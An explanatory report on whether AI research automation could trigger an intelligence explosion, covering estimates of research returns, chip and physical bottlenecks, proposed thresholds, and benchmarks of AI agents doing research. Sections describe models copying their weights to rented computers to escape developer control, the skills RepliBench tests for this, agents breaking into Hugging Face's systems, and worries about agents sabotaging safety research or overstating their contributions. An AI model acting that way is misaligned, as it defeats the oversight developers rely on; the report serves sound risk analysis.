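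The true value of *r* may be lower than these estimates, because researchers measured it over years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress they credit to software may have come from extra chips. It could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to more researchers, which would understate *r* if one genius can do what a thousand mediocre researchers can't. Counting researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, so their total depends on where they draw the field's boundaries.

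Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates, which gives *r* of about 1.4. They start from recent estimates that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The formula above gives 82%, not 76%, for the same *r*. The difference arises because the averaged estimates imply that doubling the researchers at work makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems odd, since researchers who work at the same time tend to get in each other's way, and Whitfill and Wu rule it out by assumption. If doubling the researchers only doubles the speed, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. With *r* at 1.2, it takes about three years. All of these times are short, so if *r* is above 1 and nothing else slows progress, its exact value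 matters less than one might expect.

Training time could slow this process, though. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. To keep that pace, AI systems would have to improve without being retrained from scratch, or training would have to become much faster. Both are possible to some degree, since developers already improve finished models with further training, and more efficient algorithms shorten training runs. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that never reaches such a point but is still faster than exponential, and this could be far too fast for anyone to keep up with.

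### Research needs chips as well as researchers

Extra researchers are of little use if they have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. One convenient model sets the speed of progress proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computing power. Doubling both doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.41. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the speed.

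Each doubling of software quality still doubles the AI workforce, but now research goes only 1.41 times as fast, so *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

| *r* | Time for each doubling relative to the last, if only labour matters | The same, under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

All three central estimates from Ho and Whitfill are below 2. If those estimates already separate the effect of labour from that of chips, the right-hand column is too pessimistic, but Chan and colleagues think the estimates mix the two effects.

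The square-root rule also implies how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. For the made-up company in the discussion of Anthropic's threshold, doubling the pace meant an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold that year, which would take three years at their usual threefold a year. Under the rule, researchers would have to be nine times as productive to achieve this, or more if ideas are getting harder to find.

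The square root is an assumption. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the real relationship using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, looking at how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of chips to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. Enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and an explosion would require returns so high that a constant number of human researchers could already have set one off.

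Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. When they treated computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means chips and labour can easily replace each other. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

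Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not affect the estimates. If the ratio changed a lot, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it depends on how many large experiments each company could run.

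Much therefore depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute that one large experiment would use. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and a large automated workforce might get better at this or choose its experiments more carefully. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute an experiment needs. That argument works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the largest models, the company will use the saved compute to train larger models and run larger experiments, rather than more experiments.

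Some algorithms may also help only when there are enough chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this view, progress stops when the supply of chips stops growing, however clever the algorithms. But they offer another explanation for this evidence. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms suited to more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found different ones.

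The number of chips can also grow, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This adds another feedback loop, though a slower one.

Work that only people can do would limit research much as a shortage of chips would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. With unlimited computing power, capacity can reach at most 1 / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> times what the people could manage alone, where σ (below 1) measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times when σ is 0.5, and 10 times when σ is 0, meaning progress on one task can't make up for another at all. So research can go much faster than today even if people remain a bottleneck, but it can't accelerate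 forever unless the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else runs short. They ask whether AI progress is already in a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without additional people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks.

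From past data, they estimate that algorithms about 15% more efficient raise a model's score by one ECI point. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model one point better adds at least 15% to research effort, because that effort leads to at least one more point. If it adds less, each round is weaker than the one before.

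To estimate the actual figure roughly, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, well short of the 15% needed to meet the condition. At 15% per point, research effort would have risen about ninefold.

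This suggests that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but the calculation could easily be off in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures what people get done, which is only one part of research effort. Under the square-root rule, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4%.

On the other hand, they assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year but also list an estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the required gain again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had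 grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Information that only the companies have would help most, such as how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running automated researchers.

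### Thresholds that outside researchers have proposed

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. Some of its authors work at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If the agents make everyone equally more productive, the company reaches the threshold when they more than double what each person gets done. Taken at face value, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is well past that. By then, Clymer and colleagues say, a developer should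 thoroughly understand how its people and agents train and test its models, and should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power. They worry that agents with aims of their own could sabotage safety research or use the company's chips for unapproved work.

Threshold Two puts Good's argument into a definition. AI agents cross it if they could rapidly improve themselves or other AI systems, for example within a year, until the improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills. Agents that cannot yet design a weapon would still cross the threshold if they could soon build a system that can.

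Before that point, Clymer and colleagues want developers to report new catastrophic risks to their governments quickly, including those from models in internal use, and to protect their software against both well-resourced thieves and the AI systems themselves. They accept that developers might never cross Threshold Two, because the rapid improvement it describes may be impossible. It would also be hard to test for, because the most direct test is to let the agents try, which the threshold is meant to prevent. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and say that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

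The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes something closer to a trigger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP set out to define what pacing should mean. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be.

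IFP proposes an if-then rule. Governments and companies would first work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company then crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or using existing AI more widely. IFP doesn't give a number for the threshold, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop guidelines that would include one.

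People who doubt that an explosion is coming give up little by supporting such a rule, since they think nobody will ever cross the threshold. IFP also expects that AI progress under the rule could still be much faster than today. However, the option of wider use has a problem. A company that moves its chips from research to customers earns more money, and unless the rule also limits how it spends that money, it can buy more chips and use them for research later.

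## The view that laboratories, factories and institutions set the pace

People who think the physical world sets the pace argue that projects such as new medicines and power lines are not short of intelligence, because organisations mostly can't speed them up by hiring clever people. A large drug company employs thousands of able scientists and could hire more, yet a new medicine still takes it a decade or longer. Engineers have known for generations how to build a power line, but a company may still wait years for permission to build one. On this view, an AI system as good as the best scientists would amount to a great many extra hires, who would be useful but would soon be waiting for the same trials and permits as everyone else.

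Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to become extremely capable. The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they expect AI's effects to be large but to arrive slowly, even if capabilities keep improving fast.

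### Skill that written instructions do not carry

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions. A laboratory protocol can list every step and still leave out the early signs of trouble that an experienced technician would notice. Such skill matters more in biology than in most fields because living things react to small differences in handling.

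Biological weapons programmes are a good test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because some had nearly everything else. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, and also studied those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, writes that her 2014 book disputes the usual assumption that a programme's decisive stage is the early one, when it acquires what it needs. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that success depends more on how a programme organises its work, manages its people and lets them learn from each other.

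The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, so it did not lack scientists. It did produce weapons, but Ouagrham-Gormley titled her chapter on it "Failed Integration". An online *Book review* concludes that a project with several phases has to join them closely, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads. If one institute develops something and another has to manufacture it, and secrecy keeps their staff apart, the second has to rediscover much of what the first learned.

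Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training. Its attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, while the nerve gas it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that poor organisation held back small programmes like this one as well as large ones, and that secrecy made things worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. A covert group can't, for example, advertise for specialists or ask outsiders why an experiment failed.

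Scholars in a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum on international security, agreed that its empirical work was outstanding. Its implications for AI are more disputed. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her position, Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. But the five programmes all date from the last century, when a group that got stuck could turn only to its own members and the published literature. An AI system would do less about bad management, but it can answer follow-up questions and suggest why something went wrong, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. That could help a covert group in particular, since it wouldn't have to recruit the colleague or trust him to keep quiet. The company that runs the model can watch for such questions and refuse them, unless the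 group has downloaded a model of its own.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how much difference a good AI coach might make. He considers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and supposes that AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning. Under these assumptions, the number of people in the world with the ability rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused this way rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is still low because hardly anyone wants to cause one. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

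Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6%. These numbers are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. His calculation also assumes that the coaching would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus in a laboratory, which only trials with novices can test.

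In a 2025 paper that CSIS cites, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could also help with tacit knowledge in states that already have a nuclear industry.

### Waiting for physical processes

Even a perfectly skilled team has to wait for cells to grow, concrete to harden and patients to recover or not. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on this kind of waiting, and suppose AI makes everything else *s* times as fast. The project then takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s* of its original time, so it goes faster by a factor of

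1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/*w*.

| Share of time spent waiting | Everything else twice as fast | Everything else ten times as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If half of a project's time is waiting, making everything else instant only halves the total, and if a tenth is waiting, the project can go at most ten times as fast. In the top row, making the other work ten times as fast gives nearly all the possible benefit, and an AI system that works infinitely fast adds almost nothing more. This is the best argument that a superhuman scientist might change some fields much less than its test scores would suggest.

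Narayanan (2026) gives the example of clinical trials in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers. Trials of a treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes 4 years to design and 12 years to test. An AI system that designed it overnight would cut the total only from 16 years to 12.

The same arithmetic applies when the slow part is other people. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of software engineers' work before AI agents took much of it over. If that third became instant and the rest stayed the same, a project would go 1.5 times as fast. The rest is working out what customers need, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. He thinks these parts may be growing.

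### Permission, money and trust

Many projects need things that only other people can provide. An AI system can write propaganda, as CSIS observes, but it can't supply an audience that trusts the source. It can draw up plans for a factory, but somebody has to sell it the land, lend it the money and sign the permits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that AI's effect on the world depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and that intelligence is only one source of power. Other sources include money, equipment, legal authority and the cooperation of others. An AI system that rewrites its own code may become more intelligent, but that alone doesn't give it any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, and they recommend keeping them there. For example, a society could refuse to let AI systems run its power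 plants, however capable they became.

They divide the route from invention to effect into four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. The last stage takes decades. When electric motors arrived, factory owners first tried putting them where the steam engine had been and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged, with disappointing results. According to Narayanan, it took 40 years to learn that electricity could power machines wherever they were placed, and to rebuild factories around the assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws. Some institutions take even longer to change, such as air traffic control, which runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

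Slow adoption may also slow AI development. *Lab vs. Life* compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have to learn from people who use their products, so a laboratory can't advance far beyond what its customers use. Waymo's self-driving cars, which date back about 20 years, fit that description, but software that improves software may not, because a company can test much of it internally.

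People can also have good reasons to withhold trust. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and they are always the same ones, a company can give it only those. If its failures are random, the company has to check everything. Narayanan says an agent can't yet be general-purpose, fully automated and fit for high-stakes work at the same time. A power company that refuses to let today's agents run the grid is using good judgment, and it could quickly change its mind if reliability improved.

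This view gives capability thresholds a smaller role. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a 2025 essay as arguing that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. They don't reject measurement, though, and in the guide they describe plans for an early-warning system that would detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They regard such capabilities as necessary for a large effect, but not always sufficient.

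### Where slow adoption offers no protection

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but is much more worried about AI's risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agree with him that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The argument from electricity therefore offers no reassurance about a person who wants to use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

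For biology, they rely on the other limits. An attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, and governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures to restrictions on AI models because the measures work whether or not AI played a part, and because they think openly available models are only months behind the best ones. But safety then depends on governments carrying out these measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American record on this as underwhelming.

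AI research is another awkward case for this view, because the companies that build AI systems are also their keenest users and need no regulator's approval to reorganise their own research around them. They may be short of chips, but they can avoid most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan said in July that he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it, since a system that builds its own successor would still face limits outside the laboratory. However, a footnote in the 2025 guide says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

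### Ways around the limits

An AI system that can't do physical work could pay contractors to follow its instructions, or order experiments from companies that do laboratory work for a fee, some of it with robots. It would then rely on their tacit knowledge instead of learning it. This is a strong answer for lawful projects, and many small drug companies already work this way. A project with a harmful aim has to hide its purpose from everyone it hires, so it faces the problems that secrecy caused the weapons programmes.

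AI could also reduce the number of times anyone has to wait. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of waiting, for a total of 80 weeks. Instant thinking cuts this to 40 weeks, as in the formula. But if the laboratory can run a hundred experiments at once, and choosing them better reduces the number of rounds to 4, the project takes 8 weeks. The formula doesn't include this saving because it holds the total waiting time fixed. Running experiments in parallel works well when each attempt is cheap and doesn't depend on the last one. Building a hundred chip factories to find the best layout would be too expensive, and a study of how patients are doing after five years still takes five years.

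Sometimes people can redesign a process to avoid the slow step. The first Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War, took about 230 days each to build, but by 1943 the typical time was around six weeks. Shipyards made large sections separately and welded them together, and they overcame a shortage of skilled workers by dividing the work into tasks that newcomers could learn quickly. An AI system that is good at planning might find similar ways to save time or skilled labour elsewhere.

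Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent case, and both sides can cite it. Helped by years of earlier research, scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time in between, so a cleverer designer would have saved almost no time. Yet the whole process took less than a year, when trials alone often take more than ten years. It was faster because governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and developers overlapped stages they would usually do one after another.

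In both emergencies, governments supplied enormous sums and the public accepted unusual measures. Permission and money therefore look like the more basic limits, since people with enough of both can often shorten the wait. An AI system doesn't get that kind of backing just by being clever, but it might get it from a government at war or a company afraid of its rivals that decided handing over control was the quickest way to win.

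### What would count against each side

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). If that happens, and a new drug, power line or chip factory still takes about as long in 2035 as it does today, that would be strong evidence that these projects were not limited by a lack of intelligence.

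If organisations that rely on AI began to finish such projects in a third of the usual time, that would count against the physical-limits view. The projects compared would need to have similar budgets and face the same laws, since wartime funding and emergency powers can speed up projects without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their position hard to test. They call their thesis almost tautological, say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, and decline to describe what the world will look like in 2035. But their claim that reorganisation takes decades can be tested, because it would be false if most hospitals or factories rebuilt their work around AI within ten years. The opposing view is also hard to test, because its supporters can always explain slow progress by saying that AI isn't good enough yet. To make it testable, they would need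 to say in advance which AI test result should be followed by faster projects, and how soon.

Evidence about drugs and factories will take years to arrive because the projects themselves take years. The importance of tacit knowledge can be tested sooner. If newcomers with an AI coach learned a harmless but difficult laboratory technique as well as people with months of supervised training, most of the barrier to individual skill that Ouagrham-Gormley describes would be gone. If newcomers kept failing with successive models, even as the models' written answers surpassed those of experts, her case would be much stronger.

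## Can AI systems copy themselves or build a better successor without people?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so the waits and permits that slow medicine and construction affect it much less. An AI system could produce another in two ways. It could copy itself by getting the same model to run somewhere else, or it could build a more capable successor, which takes research, experiments and a long training run.

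A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it. If a model copied its weights to rented computers and kept paying the rent, the copy would keep running even if the developer switched off all of its own servers. Breaking out of a test environment is a smaller step, because an AI agent can attack outside computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

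Early tests, such as those by ARC Evals in 2023, focused on copying, and Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for it. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced that threshold to a checkpoint, which called for further tests rather than stronger safeguards, and added thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's framework also has thresholds for AI research but none for copying, which it lists only as a research category.

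A likely reason for the change is that a copy is only as capable as the original, which the developer has already tested, while a successor could have abilities that nobody has tested for. A copy also needs expensive chips, and the developer has far more of them. Companies are trying hard to automate AI research because it would be very valuable to them, but no customer wants a model that copies itself without permission. Still, the two abilities are more dangerous together, since a model that escaped and could do AI research might improve itself where nobody was watching.

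### Tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, splits copying into four skills. A model has to obtain its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there outside human control. The Institute's *RepliBench* measures these skills with 86 tasks in 20 groups. After first running it on five frontier models, the Institute concluded that they posed no credible threat, although they succeeded at many parts of the process. They could rent computers from cloud companies and take weights protected only by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers and to keep a copy running reliably.

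The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying in place.

The Institute judged that models were still unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do, and a real attempt would need several of them to succeed in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60% of the time, the whole chain would work only 13% of the time. The chain can improve quickly once the steps are fairly reliable, and at 90% per step it would work 66% of the time. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because a model could retry a failed step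 if nobody had noticed, and a model that is good at one step is probably good at others.

The Institute had not seen any model try to copy itself without being prompted. But these scores and judgements are from 2025, and the models of 2026 are much better at long tasks. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that recent models can get into a real company's systems, and copying requires some similar abilities. The Institute's verdict on real-world conditions may therefore no longer hold.

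### The stages of building a successor

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and choosing between them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A company that builds a frontier model must also manage a long training run and write software to serve the finished model to customers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on the company's own coding agents, gives the most detailed public figures on how well AI handles these stages. OpenAI estimates how often agents complete a task without human help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for some other kinds of work. Anthropic has described the same division of labour in less detail.

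| Stage | Who does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which problems to work on | People | Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals |
| Proposing experiments | People, with AI assisting | Claude can design experiments once people have chosen the problem and a way to score it |
| Writing research code | AI writes most of it, and people direct and review | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026 |
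| Running small experiments towards a fixed goal | AI alone | Claude rewrites, runs and times training code by itself |
| Building research infrastructure | People, with AI assisting | Agents at OpenAI succeed alone 43% of the time |
| Launching training runs | People, with AI assisting | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | AI, mostly alone | 79% |
| Analysing results | People, with AI assisting | 58% |
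| Writing software to run the finished model | People, with AI assisting | 25% |
| Deciding which results to trust and when to give up | People | Anthropic counts this among the remaining human advantages |

Even at the best of these rates, 79% for monitoring training runs, an agent fails about one time in five, so a person has to be ready to step in. Success also falls as tasks get longer. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Building a frontier model involves many such tasks, and many of them depend on each other.

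OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, unless the system relies heavily on human direction. The claim may be fair as OpenAI worded it, since interns are supervised, but it only covers what agents can do with help.

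Anthropic created its R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its AI research is automated. The index estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of that research in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work it led. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If Claude tends to exaggerate its contribution, the index will be too high, and nobody outside the company can check. The increase would still be large, though, if the true figure for August were half as high.

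### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is a measure that can be used to compare models from different companies. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a skilled person eight hours.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

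P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β log<sub>2</sub>(h/t)</sup>)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β describes how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.6 (both numbers are invented). It then completes 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 1.6 hours. Someone who plans to leave the model unsupervised should care more about the 80% horizon than the 8-hour one.

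Time horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. Anthropic estimates that horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before that. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR said only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for the best models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model completes almost every task, that length is longer than most of the tasks in the set, so success or failure on one or two long tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to either pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one or guess how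 long the tasks would take them.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a result from Anthropic to try to get round the problem. Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, so the blog infers that the model's horizon is probably above 40 hours. That may be right, but three tasks are very weak evidence. A 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on such tasks runs from about 9% to 99%.

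### Tests with a score to improve

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

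This doesn't mean that AI can make real training 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and a company's own training code has presumably had most of the easy improvements already. The human figure also covers at most one day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code.

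Anthropic has also tried a harder problem: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the method they found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A long search for a higher score on one test may well find a method that works only under the conditions of that test.

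Later models are better still. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 from its system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes with each release. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. METR found this version substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, at tasks whose results can be verified. METR was uncertain whether it could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but thought this unlikely.

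Anthropic also told METR that the model solved a clear majority of the tasks in an internal benchmark representing about a month of unpublished academic research. If those tasks resemble the research that produces better models, this is the most important result of its kind so far. It is among the hardest to judge, because Anthropic wrote the benchmark and reported the score.

High scores on AI research benchmarks may not carry over to work at a frontier company. In July, METR (2026) observed that the problems in these benchmarks often don't reflect frontier research. Agents might do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. Most of these benchmarks also have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours.

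The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a better guide in this respect because many people have already worked hard on the same code. METR (2026) reviewed the contest's records in April and found four from late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent, always together with a person. It found the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". All four agents were systems built specially for machine learning research. AI may have improved on this since. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the company Prime Intellect has reported agents that beat its human baseline in a large automated search on the same problem.

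### Tests without one

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would do without a score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The answers weren't on the internet, so the agents couldn't look them up or recall them from training.

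The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for chips, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a top conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They even came up with hypotheses much like the original authors' starting hypotheses, but they went wrong when they tested them. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration, but settled on one method after 5 hours because it showed some early promise. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that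 no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a huge leap.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism didn't help much. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

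Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the model or its software had caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, but it made the opposite budgeting mistake. According to R&D World, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 or so hours.

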